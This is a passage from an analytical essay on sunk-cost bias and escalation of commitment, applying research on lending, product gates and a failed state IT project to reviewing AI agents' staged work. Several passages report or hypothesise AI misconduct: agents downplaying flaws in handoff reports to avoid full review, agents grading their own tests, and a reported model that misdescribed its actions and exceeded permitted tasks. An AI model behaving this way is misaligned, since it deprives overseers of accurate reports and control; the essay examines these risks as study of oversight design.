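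The evidence for vicarious justification is weaker than the evidence that connection changes decisions. After seeing how the predecessor's choice had turned out, students who had written about teamwork rated their feelings about themselves at 3.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.67 for those who had written about working alone. This difference statistically accounted for part of the extra investment. But 3.00 is the midpoint of the scale, so the connected students felt neutral on average and had little bad feeling about themselves to relieve by investing more. The perspective-takers may instead have thought of BG's reasons for choosing Consumer Products and found them convincing.

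The connected students gave the failing division slightly more than half of the money, while the comparison groups gave it between 33% and 39%. Armstrong's students gave 54.1% to failing choices of their own. The two sets of experiments used different budgets and kinds of spending, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that an unconnected newcomer is more willing than the original decision-maker to move money away from a failing choice, and that a sense of connection can remove most of that difference.

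### Costs that a stranger paid

The preprint's experiments don't show whether the amount a predecessor spent affects the newcomer, because that amount never varied. In the investment task, the predecessor had always spent $5 million, and students in the hiring task weren't told what hiring Ken had cost. Gunia and colleagues therefore measured how far students sided with a predecessor, and the money may have made no difference.

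*The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) reports eight experiments with a total of 6,076 participants, more than forty times as many as in the preprint. Across a range of scenarios, people stuck with a worse option because of what somebody else had paid for it. APS's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes one scenario, in which participants had to say whether they would go on eating a cake that they, a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger had bought. Past spending swayed people whoever had bought the cake, and how close they were to the buyer made no obvious difference.

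Quartz's *Sunk costs make us feel chained to other people's bad decisions too* reports that participants were also reluctant to recommend that *others* walk away. This matters for checkpoints where the reviewer only advises and someone else decides.

Self-justification does not easily explain the finding about strangers, because people have no reason to defend a stranger's purchase. The finding also counts against the idea that the newcomer must feel connected to the predecessor. But the two papers measured different things, so they need not conflict. Students who felt no connection to BG may still have been swayed by his $5 million. Their study had no version in which he had spent nothing, so it would not have detected this influence.

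The same gap affects an argument by Białek and colleagues. They considered whether responsibility made no difference because participants had treated another person's decision as their own, but rejected this because participants would then have given more to failing divisions than to successful ones. That is a good argument against the kind of escalation Staw found, but it doesn't rule out an interpersonal sunk-cost effect. The first $10 million had already been spent in every version of the story, so a sunk-cost effect would have raised all the allocations.

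Two more recent preprints rule out another possible explanation, that people dislike waste no matter who made the investment. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people. In some scenarios, described as "waste-free", the earlier investment could serve a new goal if the person changed course. Even in these scenarios, another person's effort made participants more likely to persist.

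Rejecting work at a checkpoint is like a waste-free scenario when the team can salvage the work. The preprint suggests that if people are bothered by abandoning a colleague's plan rather than by losing the work, a reviewer may not be impartial even when they know most of the code will survive. This is an inference from scenarios about human effort, but researchers could test it quite easily by telling some reviewers that the work is reusable and others that it isn't.

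The same preprint also reports that someone else's effort could increase persistence even *more* than the participant's own, which is a stronger reason to doubt the advice to bring in somebody new. A third experiment produced evidence that social expectations might be responsible. This seems plausible, since people are free to throw away their own Saturday's work but may feel they owe something to a friend who gave up a Saturday. The last experiment found no evidence that it mattered whether the participant had taken part in the original decision or the other person had made it alone. If self-justification were the main cause, taking part should have made people more persistent.

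*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments that measured behavior in a controlled task. Participants persisted more after investing their own effort and, in the second experiment, also when a partner had invested effort. Earlier studies of the interpersonal effect had relied on surveys, so this result makes it less likely that the effect exists only in people's answers to hypothetical stories.

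### When the colleague can see the decision

In that second experiment, participants were also more likely to persist when they believed their partner could see their decision, which the researchers had not predicted. Olivola, however, found no difference in the interpersonal sunk-cost effect when the people who had borne the cost could see others honouring it.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that 40% of people persist when their partner has invested nothing and can't see them, and 50% persist when the partner has invested something. Now suppose that visibility adds ten percentage points in each case:

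| | Partner invested nothing | Partner invested effort |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cannot see the decision | 40% | 50% |
| Partner can see the decision | 50% | 60% |

In these invented figures, visibility makes everyone more persistent, as in the preprint. But the partner's investment adds ten points whether or not the partner is watching, as in Olivola's experiments. The studies may also really disagree, because a partner people believe is watching may affect them more than an observer they have to imagine.

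The distinction affects what an organisation should look for. If a reviewer becomes more lenient by the same amount when a colleague can see the verdict, however much that colleague has invested, the reviewer will be too lenient at stage two as well as at stage nine. Hiding the reviewer's name would then help throughout the project, but it wouldn't remove the extra leniency that builds up as the colleague invests more.

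People may have good reason to care about how they look when they abandon something. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people. Observers considered decision-makers more trustworthy if they escalated than if they backed out, and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust was justified, since people who had escalated returned 15% more money than people who had backed out. A reviewer who rejects a colleague's nearly finished project could therefore lose some of that colleague's trust even if the rejection is correct.

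There is only poor evidence that making reviewers answerable for their decisions would counteract this. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) to reproduce the effects of accountability on escalation. They kept as close as possible to the original materials and procedure and, when they did not find the original effects, tried again with a stronger form of accountability.

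### The launcher, the teammate and the outsider

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, and almost all of them were about continuing or reinvesting, so applying them to a checkpoint is an inference. The person who launched the agent seems the most prone to escalation of the likely reviewers. That person made the original decision, probably still likes the approach, and may have spent a lot of time writing instructions. How much this matters for code depends on how often that person also reviews the result.

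Someone who typed a short request and let the agent plan the rest may feel little responsibility for the design, and may barely know what it is. Such a person has less to justify than Staw's students, who chose a division themselves. The feeling of responsibility could grow if the same person approves each stage, because rejecting stage nine for a flaw already present at stage four means admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake.

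Even an outside expert who has approved eight stages is no longer independent of them when reviewing the ninth. To get the benefit that Staw's experiment suggests, an organisation would need a different outsider for the late review. That person would take longer to understand the project and might miss flaws that a familiar reviewer would catch.

A teammate who takes over the review has no decision to defend at first, but can be biased in other ways. They probably share the launcher's preferences, know how much effort the launcher put in, and expect to work with that person again. If the launcher casually explains the project to them, the teammate is doing something close to what Gunia and colleagues asked of their perspective-takers. In the preprint, another person's effort could count for more than one's own, so the teammate might even be more lenient than the launcher. One result is not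 enough to expect this in general, but it is a reason not to treat a colleague's review as independent.

Outsiders are the least exposed, but Olivola's results suggest that even they aren't immune. In the earlier example of a late checkpoint with no salvage, the correct threshold for rejection was a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a reviewer who counted half of the discarded work used 17.5%. An outsider who counted a quarter of it would use 13.75%. Replacing the launcher with this outsider would halve the range of probabilities at which work is wrongly approved. Both fractions are invented, and no experiment has measured them for reviewers of agents. Not telling the outsider how much has already been invested in the project might remove some of the remaining error.

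It is also unclear whose investment a reviewer of agent work would be honouring. In the experiments on interpersonal effects, other people had made the investment. An agent gives up no free time by working through the night, and if social expectations drive the effect, reviewers may feel no obligation to it. They could still feel obliged to the colleague who spent two days preparing the project, or the manager who paid for it. In that case, the agent's hours would matter less than how much a person had visibly put in, and reviewers might find it easier to reject a long run that somebody started with one sentence than a short one that a colleague had carefully set up.

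## Bank officers who avoided the review of risky loans

Most of the evidence for replacing the decision-maker comes from experiments in which people played executives of fictitious companies. Banks offer a test outside the laboratory, because loans can take years to go bad and the people in charge of them change in the meantime. Some bank decisions are also more like a checkpoint than the funding decisions in the experiments, because an officer who rates a borrower or an executive who writes off a loan is judging how sound an existing loan is.

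### What a worse rating sets off

A bank gives each business borrower a risk rating, an estimate of how likely the borrower is to repay, and revises it as the borrower's fortunes change. *Rating Credit Risk*, a handbook from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks in the US, recommends that the rating help determine who may approve a loan, how much the bank lends and at what price. It also recommends that staff review riskier borrowers more often. Problem loans generally need close supervision by management and by workout specialists, who try to rescue the loans or recover the money. An officer who downgrades a borrower may therefore lose some control over the loan.

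McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined commercial lending decisions in an organisation that was trying to limit escalation of commitment. They found that monitoring decision-makers more closely and changing the decision-maker each reduced escalation.

Escalation is hard to identify in lending because giving a struggling borrower more money can be the right decision. Suppose a business owes $1 million, and the bank could recover $500,000 by calling in the loan today. Lending another $100,000 might keep the business open. The bank gains $50,000 if the new loan raises the expected recovery to $650,000, but loses $40,000 if the expected recovery rises only to $560,000. A record of the extra $100,000 doesn't show which of these the bank expected.

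The evidence for escalation is stronger if the original officer keeps lending where a new or closely watched officer would stop. But banks that intervene after a downgrade do so with their weakest borrowers, and any sensible officer lends less to those. New lending would fall even if the intervention had no effect, so a fair comparison needs borrowers in similar financial trouble.

### How officers avoided intervention

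McNamara and colleagues also found an effect the organisation had not intended. When they faced intervention, some decision-makers resisted downgrading borrowers and escalated their commitment to them. The paper calls this *intervention avoidance*.

A hypothetical bank might rate its loans from 1 (safest) to 8. It would monitor a loan more closely at a rating of 5 and assign it to a new officer at 6.

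1. A borrower rated 4 loses its biggest customer, and the officer privately thinks that it now deserves a 6.
2. Recording a 6 would mean handing over the client and having a colleague go through the file. The officer may fear criticism, or may sincerely believe that a stranger would call in the loan too soon.
3. The officer leaves the rating at 4 and notes that sales should recover.
4. Nobody else looks at the loan. When the borrower asks for another $200,000, the same officer decides, and the file describes a fairly healthy business.
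5. Three months later, the honest rating is 7. A jump from 4 to 7 would make people ask why there had been no warning, so the officer now has an earlier rating to defend as well as an earlier loan.

The last step is a guess based on research on self-justification. It would explain why officers who resisted downgrades also escalated, but a simpler explanation is that officers who are especially attached to a borrower may do both.

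Officers may also downgrade borrowers late because they are slow to change any rating, not because they want to avoid review. In *Risk and return in organizational decision making*, McNamara and Bromiley (1999) also used records of commercial lending decisions and found that managers were conservative in their adjustments. General slowness should affect every step of the scale and delay upgrades as much as downgrades, whereas avoidance should leave an unusually large number of borrowers at 4, the last rating before intervention begins.

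Officers shade ratings when they have a reason to, even without a sunk cost. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, analysed almost 250,000 retail loan applications. Officers whose incentives depended on loan volume manipulated ratings significantly, even where the bank computed them only from "hard" information, meaning figures rather than personal impressions. The officers were assessing loan applications, not loans going bad, so this wasn't escalation. But it shows that a bank can't rely on a formula to prevent manipulation if the people who enter the figures want a particular result.

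Intervention avoidance can make a review system look much better than it is. Suppose 100 borrowers get into trouble and officers are attached to 30 of them. Without any review, officers would make bad lending decisions for 60% of those 30 and 10% of the other 70, or 25 in total. The bank then introduces a review that starts when an officer downgrades a borrower, and the officers never downgrade the 30.

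| | 70 borrowers downgraded and reviewed | 30 borrowers not downgraded | Total bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review system | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Review has no effect | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Review halves bad lending | 3.5 | 18 | 21.5 |
| Review halves bad lending, but officers who avoid it lend more | 3.5 | 22.5 | 26 |

In the second row, the review is useless, but a manager who saw bad lending to 10% of reviewed borrowers and 60% of unreviewed ones might well conclude that it is very effective. In the third, the review works, but it misses the borrowers for whom it could make the most difference. In the last, officers who avoid the review make bad loans to 75% of the borrowers they shield from it, instead of 60%, and the bank ends up slightly worse off than with no review system. These figures are invented, and whether a real bank gains or loses overall depends on how many officers avoid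 the review and how much more bad lending they do when they avoid it.

### New executives and old loans

Replacing a bank's senior managers affects many loans at once. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years to find out whether new senior managers were less committed to problem loans than the managers they replaced. They used provisions and write-offs as signs that a bank had acknowledged its losses. A *provision* is money that the bank deducts from this year's profit to cover loans it expects to go bad. A *write-off* removes a loan from the accounts because the bank no longer expects repayment.

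Executive turnover predicted both loan-loss provisions and write-offs. The self-justification explanation implies this, since new executives, unlike the old ones, had no lending of their own to defend. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so it seems that recorded losses weren't simply getting executives fired.

But new executives may have a different motive for recording losses. Losses announced in their first months look like the predecessor's fault, and they make later years look better by comparison. Accountants call this a "big bath". Suppose a bank's loans will eventually lose $10 million and the old executive has set aside $6 million in provisions. An unbiased successor would add $4 million. One who wanted to blame the predecessor might add $8 million, then return the unneeded $4 million to profit over the next few years. Turnover predicts higher provisions in both cases,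 so researchers can tell them apart only by comparing the provisions with later losses. The increase in write-offs is a little harder to explain this way, because it is awkward to write off a loan that the borrower is still repaying, but a new executive could still write off doubtful loans sooner.

Hidden loan problems could also cause both the turnover and the losses. A board that learns of bad loans before they appear in the accounts may remove the executive and tell the successor to clean up. The losses would then follow the turnover, as Staw and colleagues found, even if the successor's fresh view had no effect. Departures unrelated to the bank's condition would give a better test. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* examines such changes at Indian banks and notes that an incoming chief executive knows much less about the bank than insiders do. This suggests another reason for large provisions,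 since a new chief executive who can't yet tell good loans from bad might set aside extra money as a precaution.

So the California result is good evidence that new people treat inherited loans differently, but it gives less support to the claim that they judge them better. The same doubt applies to a new reviewer of agent work, who takes no blame for a flaw in someone else's project and may get some credit for finding it. In the earlier example of a late checkpoint, where the correct threshold for rejecting work was a 10% chance of a flaw, a newcomer keen to find fault might reject at 5%. The newcomer would then spend $20,000 on reworking a project with a 6% chance of a flaw, to avoid an expected loss of $12,000.

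A little evidence comes from outside banking. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon used a working organisation to test two common pieces of advice about escalation, because most of the support for them had come from studies of students. They found only "conditional support" for giving the first decision and the later ones to different people, and none for reducing the risk associated with a project's failure.

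Replacing a lender can also end a useful relationship, since small local banks often lend on the strength of their long history with a borrower. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* used records of small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and found that those in smaller counties escalated more on bad loans than those in larger counties, after controlling for psychological and social influences on escalation. It attributes this to relationship banking and recommends that small banks weigh the costs against the benefits. The officer who knows a borrower best may therefore be the least willing to give up on the loan. However, a bank in a small county may also have fewer other customers to lend to, which would make it more reasonable to keep a struggling one.

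### Who decides what a late checkpoint is told

The lending study suggests that a strict late checkpoint in an agent project can shift the bias to an earlier stage, though this is an inference, since the study involved bank staff and not agents or the people who supervise them. Suppose an outsider fully reviews stage nine only if the handoff report from stage eight lists an unresolved serious problem. The outsider may be perfectly impartial, but someone has to decide whether a problem counts as serious, and that may be the colleague who launched the project or the agent that did the work. If they call it minor, the outsider never sees it, and the checkpoint stops fewer flawed projects than the outsider's own record would suggest.

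A stricter checkpoint gives people more reason to do this. Let c be what a full review costs the person who reports a problem, in time, embarrassment and lost control. Suppose the organisation also fully reviews a random share s of the work that people report as sound, such a review finds a concealed problem with probability d, and being caught costs the person a further F. Reporting the problem costs c, while hiding it costs s × (c + d × F) on average. Hiding is cheaper whenever

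F < c × (1 − s) / (s × d)

If the organisation checks 20% of the supposedly sound work and finds 80% of the concealed problems in it, the penalty F must be at least five times c, the burden of a full review, before hiding a problem is no longer worthwhile. If that burden doubles, F must double too. The formula leaves out honesty, and many people would report the problem anyway. But it suggests that making the review less unpleasant may do as much good as punishing people who avoid it.

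The formula also shows that the incentive disappears when s is 1, because everyone then gets the full review whatever they report. Some banks similarly rotate loan officers on a fixed schedule. Downgrading a loan doesn't make an officer's replacement arrive sooner, and the officer knows that a successor will soon read the file. A fixed rule that an outsider reviews stages three, six and nine would work the same way in an agent project. It would take more work than reviewing only after bad news, and the report could still draw the outsider's attention away from the weak part.

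Some differences between handoff reports and loan files favour the reviewer. A bank depends heavily on the loan officer's opinion because it can't inspect a borrower's future, but the reviewer of an agent's code can run the code. Anthropic's evaluator did this when it clicked through the finished application, so its verdict didn't depend on the generator's account. Developers can also keep a complete log of an agent's actions and compare it with the report, whereas an officer's private doubts may never be recorded. The result on hard information is still a reason for caution. If the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, a report that all tests passed is a figure supplied by the party under review.

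Two other differences make problems harder to detect in agent work than in bank loans. A borrower in trouble eventually misses a payment, which alerts the bank however good the loan's rating, but a security hole can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. A loan officer who takes over a file can also telephone the borrower, while a new agent that starts stage nine may know only what the previous agent wrote down. If that agent left out a problem, the new one may build on the faulty part and omit the problem from its own report because it never learned of it.

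Agents and loan officers also have different motives. The officers in the lending study presumably had clients and reputations to protect. An agent has no career, and the bank evidence doesn't show whether it would play down a problem to avoid a review. Training might still produce similar behavior if it rewarded getting reports through review more than making them accurate. Researchers could test whether agents do this by giving them the same flawed work and telling only some of them that reporting a serious problem will trigger a full review. If those agents rated the flaw as less serious than the others did, that would be intervention avoidance, whatever caused it. The same experiment on people who supervise agents would show whether they behave like the loan officers.

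## New-product gates and stopping rules set in advance

The bank evidence suggests that people may hide problems when a bad report triggers a review. Companies that develop new products often review every project at fixed points instead, whatever its managers report. In this *stage-gate* method, a product moves through stages such as design and testing, with a "gate" before each new stage. At a gate, decision-makers go through a checklist of what the project should have delivered, then decide whether it is worth continuing before they invest in the next stage (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, *Assessment of Back Up Plan Delay and Waiver*, 2017). Most of the guidance on these "go/kill" decisions comes from Robert Cooper, who has written about the method since the late 1980s.

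A gate resembles a checkpoint in an agent project, but the people at a gate are also deciding whether to pay for more work.

### Gates that let failing projects through

Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, notes that companies often fail to end projects at fixed reviews even when the forecasts are unfavorable.

*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) looks at how this happened at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. In the early stages, uncertainty made it hard to show that a project's business case was wrong. Better evidence came later, but by then people were more focused on finishing the project and less inclined to update the business case. When somebody did revise it downwards, the extra attention this drew within the company seems to have made cancellation *less* likely.

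Sony Ericsson is only one company, and some of this persistence may have been sensible, since a nearly finished phone needs little further money. But agent projects could easily have the same timing problem. At stage two, a reviewer may have only a plan, which can be unconvincing but is hard to prove wrong. By stage nine, the reviewer can run the software, but the people around the project are also keener to see it finished. Extra attention may do less harm at a checkpoint than at a gate, because colleagues who gather around a rejected piece of work might repair it, but it does harm if they argue for approval instead.

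In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone (1998) proposed that managers are more reluctant to give up innovative products than small improvements to existing ones, perhaps because new ideas are exciting. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) cite that paper as evidence that managers become strongly committed to innovative projects and often keep investing in failing ones.

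Bias isn't the only possible reason for this. Forecasts about an unfamiliar product are less reliable, so a manager is right to give a bad one a little less weight when deciding whether to stop. Someone reviewing an agent's unusual design has the same difficulty, because there is little experience to show which early faults are normal.

### What helped senior managers stop

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product that was doing badly. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, 27 of 41 executives (66%) withdrew the product in a control condition, but between 45% and 100% kept it in the other conditions. All twenty academic experts who saw the financial information for this decision chose to withdraw.

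Boulding and colleagues then tested five decision aids. Giving the executives better information did little to reduce the bias. Asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch didn't help much either, and some later ignored the rule they had set. The two most effective aids were a predetermined stopping rule and a new decision-maker, but neither removed the bias completely.

It is unclear why self-written rules are so weak. People may feel entitled to change a rule they wrote, or they may choose a lenient one because they are still enthusiastic about the launch. Either way, the person who launches an agent project is probably not the best person to write its stopping rule.

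The result on information is surprising because earlier research suggested the opposite. *Early termination of failing projects* (Meyer, 2012) cites a 1984 study by Northcraft and Wolf as showing that escalation isn't a problem when decision-makers have clear financial information. How people receive the information may matter. In an experiment with 137 research and development managers using a stage-gate system, visual decision aids and advice from a consultant both made them less likely to keep funding a losing project.

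### Early opinions and later evidence

Boulding and Staelin later worked with Biyalogorsky to find out why managers persist with failing products. Managers who decided to launch a product might understand the bad news about it and carry on anyway, for instance to save face. They might instead misread the news because they made that decision. Or they might misread it because they started out with a favourable opinion of the product, in which case it wouldn't matter who had decided to launch it.

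About two-thirds of the 142 participants were full-time MBA students, and the rest were mid-level managers on an executive MBA programme. All had received some instruction in decision making. They read about the Quality Valve Company, which was considering spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for controlling truck emissions. An analyst's report predicted that the valve would be profitable.

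Ninety-eight participants decided for themselves whether to launch the valve. They read that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched it became its brand manager. The other 44 gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who made the decision. In the scenario, they then worked on a different project for two years, until the company asked them to help reassess the valve.

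By then there was news about two of the three factors that determined the valve's success:

| Factor | Importance according to the analyst | News after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 70% | Much lower than expected |
| Main competitor's response | 22% | Nothing new |
| Market growth | 8% | Higher than expected |

A production problem that nobody could correct had caused the low market share. Stopping was clearly the better choice, because the analyst now expected the valve to earn much less than the company was guaranteed to get by withdrawing it and selling the equipment. Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 participants who had opposed the launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have opposed it. Of the remaining 130 participants, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

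Participants' beliefs after the bad news strongly predicted their decisions, and their original opinions biased those beliefs in several ways. Those who had been more optimistic about the venture as a whole rated its actual market share and growth more favorably. Participants also changed how important they considered each factor, although the news contained nothing about importance. The further their rating of a factor fell, the less important they made it. Someone whose rating of market share fell by three points on the nine-point scale would have cut its importance by about seven points out of 100, just when it had become the best reason to stop. They also counted their original optimism again in their overall judgment, although it had already influenced their ratings of the separate factors.

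People who had made the launch decision didn't update their beliefs significantly differently from people who hadn't. Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that biased beliefs were the main cause of escalation in their experiment, and that people can escalate even if they took no part in the first decision.

The experiment doesn't show that involvement is harmless, though. Involvement had a barely significant effect on the decision before the analysis accounted for people's updated beliefs. Afterwards the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.12), but the estimate had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.80 on the model's scale. Both figures mean that involvement more than doubled the odds of keeping the valve. Fewer than 40 people in the analysis had low involvement, too few to rule out an effect of that size.

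Those people were not complete outsiders, since they had studied the valve and given their opinions on it. A separate group of 59 rated how committed, accountable and responsible they felt, averaging 5.1 out of 9 with low involvement and 7.2 with high involvement. This is also a single laboratory study, mostly of students. However, in a repeat of the control condition from the 1997 experiments, 12 of 20 participants (60%) stopped, close to the 66% of senior executives who did.

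### How an earlier approval can mislead a later reviewer

If favourable beliefs are enough to cause escalation, a late reviewer of agent work could make the same mistake without caring about the money spent, the launcher's feelings or their own reputation. Reading that the first eight stages passed review might be enough. This is an inference, because the participants in the valve experiment formed their opinions from a forecast, not from someone else's approval.

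Suppose a reviewer has read eight approvals and puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5%. An important test then fails, and such a failure is nine times as likely in seriously flawed work as in sound work. The reviewer's estimate should rise to about 32%, far above the 10% threshold for rejection in the earlier example of a late checkpoint. But a reviewer who already thinks well of the work may look for an innocent explanation, such as an unreliable test, and treat the failure as only twice as likely in flawed work. The estimate then rises to 9.5%, and the reviewer approves.

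Starting from 5% is reasonable if the earlier reviews were good, but it is a mistake to count those reviews again when deciding how seriously to take the failed test.

Hiding the project's costs would not help this reviewer, and neither would bringing in a new reviewer who had formed the same opinion.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the later decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project. But this person would have to ignore the earlier reviews, which may contain useful evidence. An organisation could avoid this problem by asking the late reviewer to examine the work and record a provisional verdict before reading the earlier reviews. If the reviewer then moves from rejection to approval, the record will at least show that the change came from other people's opinions.

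They also suggest that decision-makers write down how they might be wrong. They warn that such analysis is unlikely to remove the bias if people didn't reach their original opinion through analysis.

### Setting the rule before the work exists

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change course if the project missed them. The other two were to make a bad outcome less threatening and to judge people by how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. Asking people to outline in detail the advantages and disadvantages of each option was less effective.

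Of these techniques, minimum targets have the best support from other research, because Boulding and colleagues found that a predetermined stopping rule helped senior executives. The earlier study by Dunegan and colleagues found no support for reducing the risk of failure, so it doesn't support making failure less threatening. FORRT records the failed attempt to reproduce the effects of accountability, which casts doubt on judging people by their decision process but not on the other two techniques.

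A minimum target for an agent project might be that the software passes a particular set of security tests, and the work goes back if it fails any of them. The people who set this target before stage one have no finished stages to lose and no opinion yet of the agent's work. Anthropic used a rule of this kind when it required fixed grades for each sprint.

A rule like this controls what happens after the reviewer grades the work, but it doesn't make the grade accurate. If the evaluator is too generous, as Anthropic's was at first, flawed work meets the threshold and the rule never applies. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend basing stopping rules on objective data. Whether a test passed is less open to a favourable opinion than whether the code is "good enough", although a determined reviewer can still decide that the test was faulty.

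Fixed rules also leave out what people learn after setting them. A team might expect to keep 80% of any work it rejects, and so set the late threshold at a 2% chance of a serious flaw. At stage nine it finds that the parts depend on each other too much for it to keep any of them. With the earlier figures, this raises the correct threshold to 10%. If the team follows its rule and rejects work with a 5% chance of a flaw, it spends $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

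Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester call persisting with a failing project a *commission error* and abandoning a promising one too soon an *omission error*. A strict stopping rule prevents some commission errors but causes some omission errors. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how well reviewers would use the freedom to make exceptions.

Consider only the work that misses its target. Let e be the share of this work that reviewers should approve anyway because of new information. Let b be the share of the rest that a reviewer would wrongly approve if free to choose. Assume that both errors cost the same and that the reviewer never misses a justified exception, which is generous to the reviewer. The rule gets a share e of the decisions wrong, and the reviewer gets b × (1 − e) wrong. So the rule does better when

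e < b / (1 + b)

If reviewers were as lenient as the participants in the valve experiment, b would be 0.52, and the rule would do better than the reviewers if fewer than about a third of the cases were justified exceptions. If careful reviewers wrongly approved only 10%, the rule would do better only if fewer than about 9% of the cases were justified exceptions. A fixed rule is therefore most useful to an organisation that has good reason to distrust its late reviewers.

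A team can keep some of the benefits of both fixed rules and later judgement. It can fix the formula for the threshold in advance but leave the rework cost open, so long as somebody other than the project's supporters estimates it. It can also reject any work that misses the target unless a person outside the project gives written reasons for an exception, much as US law presumes that some weapons programmes with large overruns should end. People can still use new information, but they have to persuade someone who has less reason to want the project finished.

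### A late refusal at OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

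InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to use the shelved model's base for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes. If the new model was developed from the shelved one, the refusal led to a delay of less than two months and some extra training, so the rework may have cost little compared with what OpenAI had already spent.

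OpenAI was under unusual public pressure. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had just paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, because a different model that was supposed to be offline had reached a public chatbot. (Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).) Another incident soon after a release would have been very embarrassing, and OpenAI might have approved the same model under less pressure. But it also had commercial reasons to go ahead, including competition with Anthropic for business customers and a developer conference the next day.

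So a company can reject a product shortly before its planned release, even when the product is better at its main job than the one it replaces. We can't infer from one case how often this happens, particularly because a company that approved a similar model would have had no rejection to announce. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was following a rule it had set in advance. Jain mentioned a bar, but also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which sounds more like a judgment made at the time than a fixed minimum.

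## Public projects reviewed late: a child-support system and US weapons programmes

Public projects usually leave a fuller record than OpenAI's private decision to shelve its model, because auditors and legislators investigate the ones that go wrong. In California, reviewers warned about a failing child-support computer system for years, but nothing forced officials to decide whether to end it. By contrast, US law ends an expensive weapons programme if its costs rise far enough, unless the Defense Secretary certifies that it should continue.

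### Warnings about a child-support system

In 1988, Congress required every state to build a computer system for finding absent parents and collecting the child support they owe. The federal government offered to pay 90% of the development costs if a state finished by autumn 1995, and Congress later moved the deadline to October 1997. California gave Lockheed Martin a $75.5 million contract in 1992 to build the Statewide Automated Child Support System (SACSS), according to Government Technology's *Big Project Woes Halt Child Support System*.

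MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* presents SACSS as a case of escalation and notes that the estimated cost had reached $260 million by 1995. That estimate covers the whole project, so it isn't comparable with the original figure, which covers only Lockheed's contract. Lockheed's share of the $260 million was a little over $100 million, and the Los Angeles Times' *Snarled Child Support Computer Project Dies* puts the contract at $103 million when the state cancelled it. The contract had therefore grown by about 36%, which is serious but much less than the usual account implies.

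The state paid outside quality-assurance contractors to check Lockheed's work throughout the project. The first three rows of the table show what the contractors found and how officials responded, as described in the California State Auditor's *Health and Welfare Agency* (1998). The later rows come from Government Technology and the Los Angeles Times' *State Admits Computer Woes as Penalty Deadline Nears*.

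| Point in the project | What reviewers or officials said | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The design had numerous flaws, which Lockheed acknowledged in writing | Carried on, with many of the flaws still unresolved in 1998 |
| System testing | Lockheed's testing was inadequate | Let Lockheed show in the next phase that the system met requirements |
| User acceptance testing | The system failed | Installed it in counties anyway |
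| Early 1997 | Logicon, an independent firm, listed 1,400 problems and doubted that they could ever be solved | Kept trying to repair the system |
| April 1997 | A committee of the state Assembly asked how bad a project had to get before the state considered ending it | Let the project run for seven more months |
| Shortly before the October deadline | The state's technology chief, John Thomas Flynn, said the system did not work | Expected to have a repair plan by January |

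(Government Technology says Logicon reported a month after the state hired it in January 1997, while MIT Sloan Management Review dates the report itself to January.)

Flynn finally cancelled the project on 20 November 1997. California had never terminated an IT project before.

The quality-assurance contractors could warn officials but couldn't stop the project. The Department of Social Services ran it at first, then the Health and Welfare Data Center did, so the officials who received the warnings were also responsible for delivering the system. Flynn's department could cancel the project but didn't have to decide by any particular date.

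A reviewer found a serious problem, inadequate testing, and the department deferred it to the next stage instead of sending the work back. This response is the closest parallel to a weak checkpoint in an agent project. One result was that information from one family's case appeared in another's, which staff called "flying data". A technical contractor thought Lockheed should have caught this in development or testing, but county staff discovered it while installing the system.

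The same contractor noted that a critical defect can hide others. If a form won't print, nobody discovers that its totals are wrong. A late reviewer who counts only the known defects in a badly broken system will probably underestimate the chance of further flaws and the cost of fixing them.

### Why the state continued

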